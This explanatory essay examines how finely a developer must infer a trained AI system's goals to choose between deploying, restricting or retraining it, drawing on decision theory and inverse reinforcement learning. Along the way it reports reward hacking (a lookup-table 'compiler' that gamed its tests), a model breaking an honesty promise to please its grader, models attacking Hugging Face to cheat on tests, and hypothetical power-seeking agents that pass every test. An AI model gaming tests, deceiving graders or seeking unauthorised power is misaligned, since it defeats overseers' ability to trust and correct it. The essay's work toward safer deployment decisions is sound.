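# Inferring an AI system's goals only up to what a deployment decision requires

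## What is being inferred about an AI system's goals, and for which decision?

Goal inference, in AI safety, is the attempt to use evidence such as a trained AI system's behaviour, training history and internal network activity to work out what goals it pursues. Before a release, a company must choose between letting customers use the system freely, releasing it with limits, and sending it back for more training. The right choice depends partly on what the system will try to do when nobody is checking. People attribute goals to one another and to animals because doing so helps to predict their behaviour, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI systems.

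A developer may not need to know an AI system's exact goal to decide whether to release it, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain but has little use for the number of millimetres. The developer might treat several possible goals as one whenever they lead to the same decision, and work only on distinguishing goals that lead to different decisions.

### How a system comes to pursue something unintended

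Developers do not write a goal into a modern AI system. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, the system attempts tasks, an automatic process scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer controls the tasks and the scores, but whatever the network ends up pursuing is a by-product of training.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most scores used to train AI systems are proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code. A system can raise such a score without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

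Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agents could see and run. A hidden set of tests combined the same features in the way a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the gap in the worst tenth of runs widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming. That seems too strong, because weaker models had larger gaps, as they would if they simply lacked skill, although the lookup table is harder to explain that way.

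An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still got past obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so the training levels did not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of going right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

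This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish it from incompetence. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they swapped the expert for a bot that took the wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the new bot and incurred repeated penalties. It would have incurred none by standing still, so its competence made the outcome worse. A system can also suffer from a flawed score and from misgeneralization at once, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

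### Why the goal has to be inferred

Good behaviour in training cannot identify an agent's goal, because many goals would have produced it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals under which each action the agent takes in training would have been the best one available. For the CoinRun agent, that set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Tests with the coin moved rule out reaching the coin, but the agent may still have been heading for the tall wall at the end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

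The same difficulty is more worrying in language models. A model whose goal is to please its grader (the automatic process that scores its work) will behave identically to one that shares its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior. They applied this method to saved stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish its task. The late-stage model broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty.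 For an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is good evidence that the late model's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader, but the measure does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake (a fitness-seeker, in the vocabulary of *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*) from one that seeks it as a means to some long-term end (a schemer).

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a developer can learn a model's goals just by asking it. An observer can start by assuming that an animal is driven to feed, flee, fight and mate, and will usually be roughly right. It is unclear which drives, if any, to assume in a language model, and a model that only converses takes no other actions that a developer could compare with what it says.

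Behaviour can also mislead, because an agent may fail at a task for lack of skill, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that observers must look inside the network as well as at its behaviour. In one of their experiments, a language model had to steer through a grid to a target square, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. One could say that the model has a slight desire for keys or that keys distract it, and it is not obvious that the difference matters.

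### Goal hypotheses and reward functions

A goal hypothesis is a candidate description of what a trained system pursues, used to predict what the system will do. "It goes right" and "it wants the coin" are goal hypotheses about the CoinRun agent. Neither is a claim about feelings. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour if the system performs well at the corresponding task. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or to have any "desire" to pursue it.

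The candidate goals are more varied for advanced systems. *What goals will AIs have?* divides the possible goals of a hypothetical future agent into those in the developers' written specification, those the developers intended, some distorted version of either, reward itself, proxies for reward, and anything else. The agent might also have several of these goals and weigh them against each other or switch between them depending on context. The three human respondents to a poll at the end of the post disagreed widely. They put the probability that reward would feature prominently among the agent's goals at 50%, 5% and 20%.

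Each of those answers is a prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence. The spread matters because two developers with the same evidence but different priors can reasonably reach different conclusions.

A reward function is a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number, and it serves as a formal stand-in for a goal. The CoinRun developers' rule gives 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. An observer could describe the trained agent with another rule, one that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call the developers' rule the intended objective and the rule that the agent appears to follow the behavioural objective. They then treat the behavioural objective as an unknown to estimate. In words, their formula is:

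probability of a reward function, given the behaviour ∝ probability of the behaviour, given that reward function × prior probability of that reward function

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Both hypotheses predict the same run on the training levels, so the odds stay even however many of those levels the observer watches. The observer then moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. If, to use invented numbers, a coin-seeking agent would do that on 5% of levels and an end-seeking agent on 90%, this one run shifts the odds to 18 to 1 in favor of the right-hand end, or a probability of about 95%.

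Whether a reward function can capture every goal is disputed. The reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines in detail, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". A developer deciding whether to release a system can probably leave the question open, since a reward function that predicts the system's behaviour well enough will do, even if it doesn't fully capture the system's goals. Reward-learning theory studies the separate question of how far behaviour can single out one reward function.

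### Loss, and the three options

In the University of Bath's *Statistical Decision Theory*, a decision problem has an unknown (here, the system's goal), a list of options, a probability for each value of the unknown, and a loss function. The loss function assigns each combination of an option and a value of the unknown a number, zero or greater, that measures how bad the result would be. An option's expected loss is the average of its losses, weighted by the probabilities. The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

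Simon Fraser University's *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* illustrates this with a journey to work. In rain, the losses are 3 for driving, 5 for public transport and 8 for cycling. In sun, they are 5, 2 and 0. A commuter who knows the weather will drive in rain and cycle in sun. A commuter who thinks rain and sun equally likely faces expected losses of 4 for driving, 3.5 for public transport and 4 for cycling, and so takes public transport, even though it isn't the best choice in either kind of weather.

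The best choice depends on the size of the values assigned to outcomes, as well as their order. In the umbrella problem from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, the walker should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, in the same order, the walker should leave it at home, because leaving it has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it has 4.

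The developer can deploy the system as it is, restrict it (for example, by giving it fewer permissions or having a person approve each change), or retrain it before any release. The University of Bath notes treat estimating an unknown exactly as the special case of a decision problem in which the options are the possible values of the unknown. A researcher who wants to name the system's goal faces this special case, but a developer choosing among the three options does not.

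### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company has trained a coding agent that has one of four possible goals. The agent may have the intended goal, which is to write the software that users ask for. It may have that goal plus a style quirk, which is a harmless habit of expression. It may be score-seeking, meaning that it aims to have its tasks marked as passed whether or not the code works. Or it may be power-seeking, meaning that it uses its work to gain access and influence that nobody granted it.

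| Goal | Prior probability | Loss if deployed | Loss if restricted | Loss if retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.60 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Style quirk | 0.30 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Score-seeking | 0.08 | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Power-seeking | 0.02 | 1000 | 50 | 30 |

Restricting a perfectly good agent means a loss of 5 in usefulness, and retraining it means a loss of 15 in money and delay. The quirk adds one unit of annoyance whatever the company does, assuming retraining would not remove it. A score-seeking agent does moderate damage if nobody reviews its code and much less if somebody does. Even retraining means a loss of 30 if the agent is power-seeking, because the company has to keep running it in the meantime.

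OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the style quirk, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the habit too. OpenAI gave the model an extra instruction in Codex, its coding tool, and for training it removed the reward and filtered the data. It did all this without having to settle whether the model in any sense wanted to talk about goblins.

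Score-seeking resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. It is harder to separate from power-seeking in practice than in the table. Rogero describes OpenAI models that mounted cyberattacks in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. The limited harm done by the score-seeking agent is an assumption of the example.

If the company knew the agent's goal, it could read the best option off the table. It would deploy an agent with the intended goal or the style quirk, restrict a score-seeking agent, and retrain a power-seeking one.

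But the company has only its prior, under which the expected loss is 21.9 for deploying, 15.6 for retraining and 6.44 for restricting. It should therefore restrict the agent, even though it is 90% confident that the agent has a goal for which deploying would be best. The 2% chance of power-seeking contributes 20 of the 21.9 expected loss from deploying. Better evidence about the goal could change the choice, but gathering it takes time and money, some of which would be spent on distinctions that don't affect what the company does. How finely must the company distinguish between the four goals?

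## When do two possible goals count as the same for a deployment decision?

Two goals count as the same for a decision if the company would do the same thing on learning that the agent had either of them. By that test, the coding agent's four possible goals fall into three groups, because the company would deploy the agent whether it had the intended goal or the style quirk. If the company will learn which group the true goal is in before it decides, distinguishing between goals within that group would not improve the decision. If it has to decide while still uncertain, using these groups can lead to a worse decision, so it needs a finer grouping.

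### Grouping goals by their best option

Let L(g, a) be the loss from option a when the agent's true goal is g. van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, writes decision problems in this form and calls the losses from one option, listed across all values of the unknown, that option's loss profile. The loss profiles are the columns of the company's loss table, while verdict equivalence depends on the rows. For each goal g, let a*(g) be the option with the smallest loss in that goal's row. Goals g and h are verdict-equivalent if

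a*(g) = a*(h)

If no goal has two options tied for best, each goal belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition of the goals.

The pattern is easier to see after subtracting the smallest loss in each row from the whole row. What remains is the regret, or how much worse each option is than the best one for that goal:

r(g, a) = L(g, a) − L(g, a*(g))

| Goal | Best option | Regret if deployed | Regret if restricted | Regret if retrained |
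|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Deploy | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Style quirk | Deploy | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Score-seeking | Restrict | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Power-seeking | Retrain | 970 | 20 | 0 |

The verdict groups are therefore {intended, quirk}, {score-seeking} and {power-seeking}.

If two options tie for some goal, the loss is the same either way, so the company can fix a rule in advance, such as taking the more cautious one. Or it can let the groups overlap, as Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) do in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*. They give each decision a "region" containing every hypothesis for which that decision would succeed, and they stop testing once all the remaining hypotheses lie inside a single region. In one application, a robot hand has to press a button. It can succeed without knowing exactly where the button is, as long as one movement works for every position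 still possible.

A company may also be willing to accept a small regret. Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, count a decision as acceptable if it is within a tolerance ε of the best, and note that the regions overlap more as ε grows. With a tolerance of 5, restricting becomes acceptable for the intended goal and the quirk as well as for score-seeking, so the company only has to find out whether the agent is power-seeking.

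With a tolerance of 7, restricting is acceptable for both the intended goal and score-seeking, and retraining is acceptable for both score-seeking and power-seeking, but no option is acceptable for both the intended goal and power-seeking. Two goals can therefore each share an acceptable option with a third goal but not with each other, so sharing an acceptable option can't define a partition by itself. Javdani and colleagues get a partition by grouping the hypotheses that belong to exactly the same regions, which here gives the original three groups.

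At a tolerance of 15, retraining is acceptable for every goal, so the company could skip testing. But retraining without testing would be a poor choice under the company's prior, which favours restricting by a wide margin. This kind of tolerance limits the company's worst possible regret but does not account for how likely each goal is.

### Learning the group is worth as much as learning the goal

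With only its prior to go on, the company restricts the agent and expects to lose 6.44. If it learned the exact goal before choosing, it would take the best option each time, and its expected loss would be

0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 8 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.54

Suppose instead that it learns only the group. It still restricts a score-seeking agent and retrains a power-seeking one. In the remaining 90% of cases it deploys without knowing whether the agent has the quirk, and those cases contribute 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 to the expected loss, as before. The total is again 1.54. The value of information, the fall in expected loss from seeing a result before choosing, is 4.90 either way.

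The same holds for any loss table. Suppose the company knows that the true goal is in a group C, and that option c is best for every goal in C. It then sees some further result x, which could be anything from a new behavioural test to a complete reading of the network. Afterwards it assigns each goal g in C a probability p(g | x), and it assigns nothing to goals outside C. Since L(g, c) ≤ L(g, a) for every goal in C and every option a, the inequality survives averaging:

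Σ p(g | x) L(g, c) ≤ Σ p(g | x) L(g, a)

So c is still the best option whatever x turns out to be, and the company does what it would have done without testing. Its expected loss, averaged over the possible results, is also unchanged, because the probabilities after a test average to the probabilities before it. Further information that only distinguishes between goals in the group therefore has no value, and paying for it leaves the company worse off.

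The proof takes the loss table as given and covers only one decision, so learning that an agent has a harmless quirk might still help with another. For example, OpenAI had good reason to trace its models' references to goblins to a reward, because it had later models to train.

Identifying only the group a goal belongs to can save a developer many tests. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an extreme example with n equally likely hypotheses, each with its own test that comes out positive only if that hypothesis is true. One hypothesis calls for one action and all the others call for another, so testing that one hypothesis is enough to choose the action. A standard method that tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible rates all the tests equally and may run n/2 of them on average, or about 500 if there are 1,000 hypotheses.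 The saving is this large only because a single clean test separates the two groups, and no such test exists for power-seeking in a language model.

### Choosing before the group is known

Now suppose that the company has ruled out the quirk and score-seeking, and gives the intended goal a probability of 98% and power-seeking 2%. The expected losses are:

- deploy: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1000 = 20
- restrict: 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 50 = 5.9
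- retrain: 0.98 × 15 + 0.02 × 30 = 15.3

Restricting is clearly the best option overall, although it is not the best option for either goal alone. A company that listed the best option for each goal and then chose from the list would consider only deploying and retraining, so its expected loss would be at least 15.3.

Restricting is a hedge, as public transport was for the commuter who did not know the weather. Philosophers have used cases like this for decades. *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) describes ten miners threatened by floodwater, all in one of two shafts, and rescuers with enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one for certain. Blocking neither is never the best choice for someone who knows where the miners are, but for someone who doesn't, it minimises expected deaths as long as each shaft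 has at least a 10% chance of holding them.

Not everyone agrees that the hedge is the right choice. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses Frank Jackson's version, in which a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs for a skin complaint. One would partly relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and one would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe the safe drug, knowing that it isn't the best one. Fred Feldman held, in a similar case, that the right act is to prescribe whichever drug would in fact cure the patient. Mason sides with Jackson but allows that people use "right" in several senses, including a retrospective one that helps them learn from what happened. Feldman's sense is of little use to a company that has to choose now. If the company restricts an agent that later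 proves harmless, it will still have chosen well, even though deploying would have been better.

If q is the probability of power-seeking, the expected losses are 1000q for deploying, 5 + 45q for restricting and 15 + 15q for retraining. Restricting, the hedge, has the lowest expected loss when q is between about 0.5% and 33%. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has no value exactly when some option that was best beforehand stays best after every possible result. So a test that might move the company's estimate of q from 2% to 1% or 10%, but never outside the range, has no value to the company, even though it gives evidence about which group the goal is in.

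The range also depends on the sizes of the losses, which the verdict groups leave out. A milder power-seeking agent might do damage of 100 if deployed instead of 1000, with the other two losses unchanged at 50 and 30. Retraining is still best for it, so it is verdict-equivalent to the original. But if the company gives the intended goal 98% and this milder goal 2%, the expected loss from deploying is only 2, and the company should deploy. With the original power-seeking goal at 2% instead, it should not deploy, even though both goals are in the same verdict group. This is consistent with the proof above, which assumed that the company already knew the group. Until it does, finding out which kind of power-seeking is possible can be very useful.

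### A grouping that is safe under doubt

A safe grouping has to keep the sizes of the regrets as well as the position of the zero. Call goals g and h regret-equivalent if

r(g, a) = r(h, a) for every option a

Equivalently, the two rows of the loss table differ only by a constant. The intended goal and the style quirk meet this condition, since both have regrets of 0, 5 and 15. The two kinds of power-seeking agent fail it, because their regrets from deployment are 970 and 70.

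Regret equivalence refines verdict equivalence, so it can split the verdict groups but not merge them. If each option has the same regret under two goals, the goals share their best options, because the best options are those with zero regret. In the running example, both equivalences give the same three groups.

To see why it is safe for every prior, compare any two options a and b. The difference between their expected losses is

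Σ p(g) [L(g, a) − L(g, b)] = Σ p(g) [r(g, a) − r(g, b)]

The two sides are equal because the amount subtracted from a goal's row is the same for both options and cancels. If two goals have the same regrets, only their combined probability affects the sum. Restricting is worse than deploying by 5 whether the agent has the intended goal or the quirk, so together the two goals contribute 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 to the comparison, whether the 90% splits into 60% and 30% or into 10% and 80%. The result holds for any probabilities, including those updated after a test, so it applies at every stage of an investigation.

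No coarser grouping can guarantee this in general. If two goals differ in how much they favour option a over option b, there is always a third goal that nearly balances the two options, and a prior under which the choice depends on which of the first two goals is among the candidates. The pettier power-seeking agent was an example, with the intended goal as the third goal.

*Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer, 2024), an economics paper, finds the same limit when it studies how much an observer could learn about someone's decision problem from which sources of information they prefer. A finite number of comparisons, with a few facts about how much more one source is worth than another, identifies the person's payoffs up to an added amount that may vary with the state of the world but not with the action. In the company's case, the unit of annoyance from the quirk is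 such an amount. Nobody could tell from the company's choices about what to test or deploy whether it was 1 or 100, as long as it was the same across all three options.

A small change in one loss can break regret-equivalence. If retraining removed the quirk, the loss from retraining an agent that has it would be 15 instead of 16, and the quirk's regrets would be 0, 5 and 14. The intended goal and the quirk would still be verdict-equivalent but no longer regret-equivalent. Merging them anyway would do little damage. If the regrets of two goals differ by at most δ for every option, replacing one goal's regrets with the other's raises the expected loss by at most 2δ times the probability of the goal replaced. Here that bound is 2 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.6, which a company could reasonably accept.

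People do not always ignore differences that are irrelevant to their choices. In a standard economic model of limited attention, someone facing two situations with identical payoffs for every option is equally likely to choose each option in both. But experiments in many settings contradict this prediction (*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, 2019). A review team might similarly treat an agent with an unsettling but harmless habit more severely than the team's own loss table justifies.

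### Learning less than everything in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have developed versions of this idea for agents that learn about their environment. Some of these agents build a model that predicts what each action will lead to, then use it to plan. Researchers usually try to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should instead build a model that is accurate where its planning depends on it.

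Their definition uses the Bellman update, a basic step in planning. The agent starts with a guess v about how good each state is. It revises the guess for a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it expects to go next:

new value of s = expected [reward + γ × v(next state)]

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the expectation depends on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of guesses if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and guess from those sets. An agent that will use only those policies and guesses can use whichever model is easier to learn.

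The set of equivalent models shrinks as the agent needs correct updates for more policies and guesses. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, describing how actions lead from state to state takes 360 independent numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, requiring the right updates for 4 independent policies and 5 independent guesses leaves at most 200 of those numbers free. Requiring them for the same 4 policies and 10 independent guesses leaves none free, so only the true model remains. A deployment decision uses a goal hypothesis in far fewer ways than this agent uses its model, but adding options to the menu can similarly split groups of goals that had counted as the same.

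Grimm and colleagues also compared the two approaches in small tasks such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained both kinds of model on the same sort of random experience, planned with each, and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. This supports the principle for cases where the intended use is known in advance. Value equivalence requires equal numbers, not just the same best policy, so it is closer to regret equivalence than to verdict equivalence.

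Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, go further and let the agent learn less than the best action. Their agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, a setting known as a bandit problem. Finding the very best of hundreds of actions takes a long time, so at each step the agent picks a target action to learn about by minimising

information needed to identify the target + β × expected squared shortfall in reward

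The designer sets β. When β is near zero, the agent learns almost nothing and acts at random. When β is very high, the agent behaves like Thompson sampling, a common method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. In experiments with simulated bandits, for many intermediate values of β, the agent settled on a good-enough action in fewer steps than it took to find the best one, and for some values it found the best action faster than Thompson sampling did.

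The same trade-off appears in the running example. Measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, identifying the agent's exact goal takes 1.37 bits on average under the company's prior, while identifying its verdict group takes 0.54. Asking only whether the agent is power-seeking takes 0.14. The company would retrain if the answer is yes and deploy if it is no, because deploying then has the lowest expected loss, even though the agent may be score-seeking. The company's overall expected loss would be 2.50, compared with 1.54 if it knew the group and 6.44 if it had no further information. The power-seeking question therefore takes about a tenth of the information needed to identify the exact goal and provides about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing the group.

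The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how hard it is to get. A style quirk shows up in ordinary output, but a power-seeking agent may have a reason to hide its goal, so the 0.14 bits the company most needs could be the hardest to get.

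## How does this differ from recovering a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function. Researchers have used the inverse method to study animals and to train machines to imitate people. A developer could also use it to investigate what a trained system pursues, but even unlimited data are consistent with many reward functions, and the method does not separate the differences among them that matter to a deployment decision from those that don't.

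### Why unlimited data are not enough

To get from behaviour back to a reward function, an observer has to assume something about how the reward function produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model and study the three most common versions. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest expected total reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent is noisier, and the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it:

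probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-entropy agent seeks both reward and a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Suppose a coding agent has just finished a program. It can submit the program immediately for a reward of 5, or run checks for no reward and then submit it for a reward of 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step, checking first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so an optimal agent checks first.

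Other reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour. One way to construct them is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for every step from s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the state "checked but not yet submitted" has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for running the checks rises from 0 to 9, and the reward for submitting checked work falls from 6 to −4. Checking first is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4, and submitting at once still earns 5. Nothing the agent does in this environment could be evidence for one reward function over the other, even though the new one seems to describe an agent that loves running checks and hates submitting checked work.

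More ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes. An agent's choice of action depends on the average reward over the possible outcomes, so reward can move between outcomes without affecting the choice, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Suppose users grant 10% of an agent's requests for extra permissions. An agent that loses 1 whether the answer is yes or no expects −1 from asking. So does an agent that gains 8 from a yes and loses 2 from a no, since 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.

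Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent determines its reward function only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Optimal behaviour determines even less, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. If submitting checked work earned 600 instead of 6, an optimal agent would behave the same way. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would go from checking about 60% of the time to practically every time, so we can infer something about the size of the rewards from how often it makes mistakes.

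These results apply to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state. An observer who has only recordings learns nothing about the rewards for steps the agent had no chance to take in them. If none of a company's test environments contains a working bank account, the recordings give no information about the agent's reward for emptying one.

### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

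Whether ambiguity is a problem depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. Skalse and colleagues write f(R) for the data that a source would supply, without limit, if the true reward function were R. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they would yield the same data. The user then wants to compute something from the reward function, g(R), such as the best way to act. This application has its own partition, which groups reward functions that give the same answer and so describes the application's ambiguity tolerance. The data suffice when, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

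f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, the data's partition has to refine the application's. The shaped reward function in the checking example would be good enough for computing the agent's best action in that same environment. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, any reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

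This also requires the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β and still recover the right ranking of policies, but any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong. Even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very different reward function. This is a serious limitation in practice because people who study AI systems have no well-tested behavioural model.

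The framework implies that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source. If two goals would produce identical transcripts in a company's tests, no benchmark score, grader's rating or expert report based only on those transcripts can distinguish them, however good the analysis.

### The deployment decision as the application

For the company with the coding agent, g(R) is the best choice among deploying, restricting and retraining the agent, given R. The application's partition then groups goals by verdict equivalence, and the company's tests suffice if any two goals that would produce the same test results also have the same best option.

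Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe an application as a set of choices with a loss for each choice under each possible reward function, the same form as the company's loss table. They object that the condition above gives only a yes or a no, so a source fails if it leaves any relevant ambiguity, even when the resulting mistakes would cause little loss. They propose picking the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across all reward functions consistent with the data.

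If the company's evidence has ruled out only power-seeking, the worst losses are 20 for deploying, 8 for restricting and 16 for retraining. The company would restrict the agent and lose at most 8. If the evidence has ruled out nothing, the worst losses rise to 1000, 50 and 30, so the company would retrain and lose at most 30. The evidence fails the yes-or-no condition in both cases, but the company could lose much more in the second.

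Lazzati and Metelli choose this rule because they assume that nobody has probabilities for the reward functions. Under the rule, the company would retrain even if the chance of power-seeking were one in a billion, so a company with probabilities it can defend would do better to use them.

Inferring a reward function for a deployment decision also changes whose reward function is inferred. In most reward learning, the observed agent is a person, and a machine uses the inferred reward function to do what that person wants, so the same function explains the data and measures success. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system infers the system's reward function only to predict what the system will do, and judges the results by its own losses. Whether checked work is worth 6 or 600 to the coding agent would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to serve the agent's goals, but the company's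 loss is the same either way if the agent checks its work.

For the same reason, the reassuring result about unchanged environments is of little use to the company, which can already watch how the agent behaves in the test environment. A reward function that predicts that behaviour adds nothing unless it also predicts behaviour in environments where the company has not yet observed the agent.

### Why neither grouping refines the other

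Goals are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in a stated set of environments. Suppose that the four possible goals in the running example would lead to the following behaviour in the company's tests:

| Goal | Behaviour in the tests | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Writes working code | Deploy |
| Style quirk | Writes working code and mentions goblins | Deploy |
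| Score-seeking | Writes code that works only on the test inputs | Restrict |
| Power-seeking | Writes working code | Retrain |

Grouping goals by behaviour gives a different partition from grouping them by verdict, and neither partition refines the other. The power-seeking agent behaves as intended in every test, so grouping by behaviour puts power-seeking with the intended goal, even though the two need different verdicts. The quirk changes the agent's behaviour but not what the company should do, so it belongs with the intended goal when goals are grouped by verdict.

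A researcher trying to recover the agent's reward function from these tests could therefore make progress that was useless to the company. With enough transcripts, they could estimate precisely how much the agent likes goblins. But if the agent never mentioned goblins and always wrote working code, the odds between the intended goal and power-seeking would stay at the prior's 30 to 1, however many tests the researcher ran.

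### When deployment differs from the tests

A power-seeking agent can pass every test without intending to deceive. The agent in the earlier example gains 8 when users grant it extra permissions and loses 2 when they refuse. In tests where users grant 10% of requests, it expects −1 from asking and behaves just like an agent that loses 1 from asking whatever the reply. If busier users in deployment grant 90% of requests, it expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 from asking, while the other agent still expects −1.

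Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward function always exists. Their theorem concerns an environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each outcome. It applies to any true reward function and any two sets of dynamics, one for training and one for deployment. For each state and action where the two sets differ, any number can be chosen as the expected reward in deployment. Some reward function will produce all the chosen numbers in deployment and still be indistinguishable from the true one based on behaviour in training.

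The proof is short. Let x be the reward for a yes and y the reward for a no. The agent's behaviour in the tests fixes one equation, and the number chosen for deployment gives another:

0.1x + 0.9y = −1

0.9x + 0.1y = 7

The solution is x = 8 and y = −2. The equations would still have a solution if the 7 were any other number, because two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other. With more than two possible outcomes, there are more unknowns but still only two equations, so a solution is even easier to find.

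The dynamics need not differ by much. If users granted 11% of requests in deployment instead of 90%, the equations would still have a solution, with x = 719 and y = −81. Skalse and Abate give a similar example of a robot on a grid. In training the floor is slippery and the robot may slide diagonally, while in deployment it goes exactly where it steers. Two reward functions that both favour going right in training favour opposite directions in deployment.

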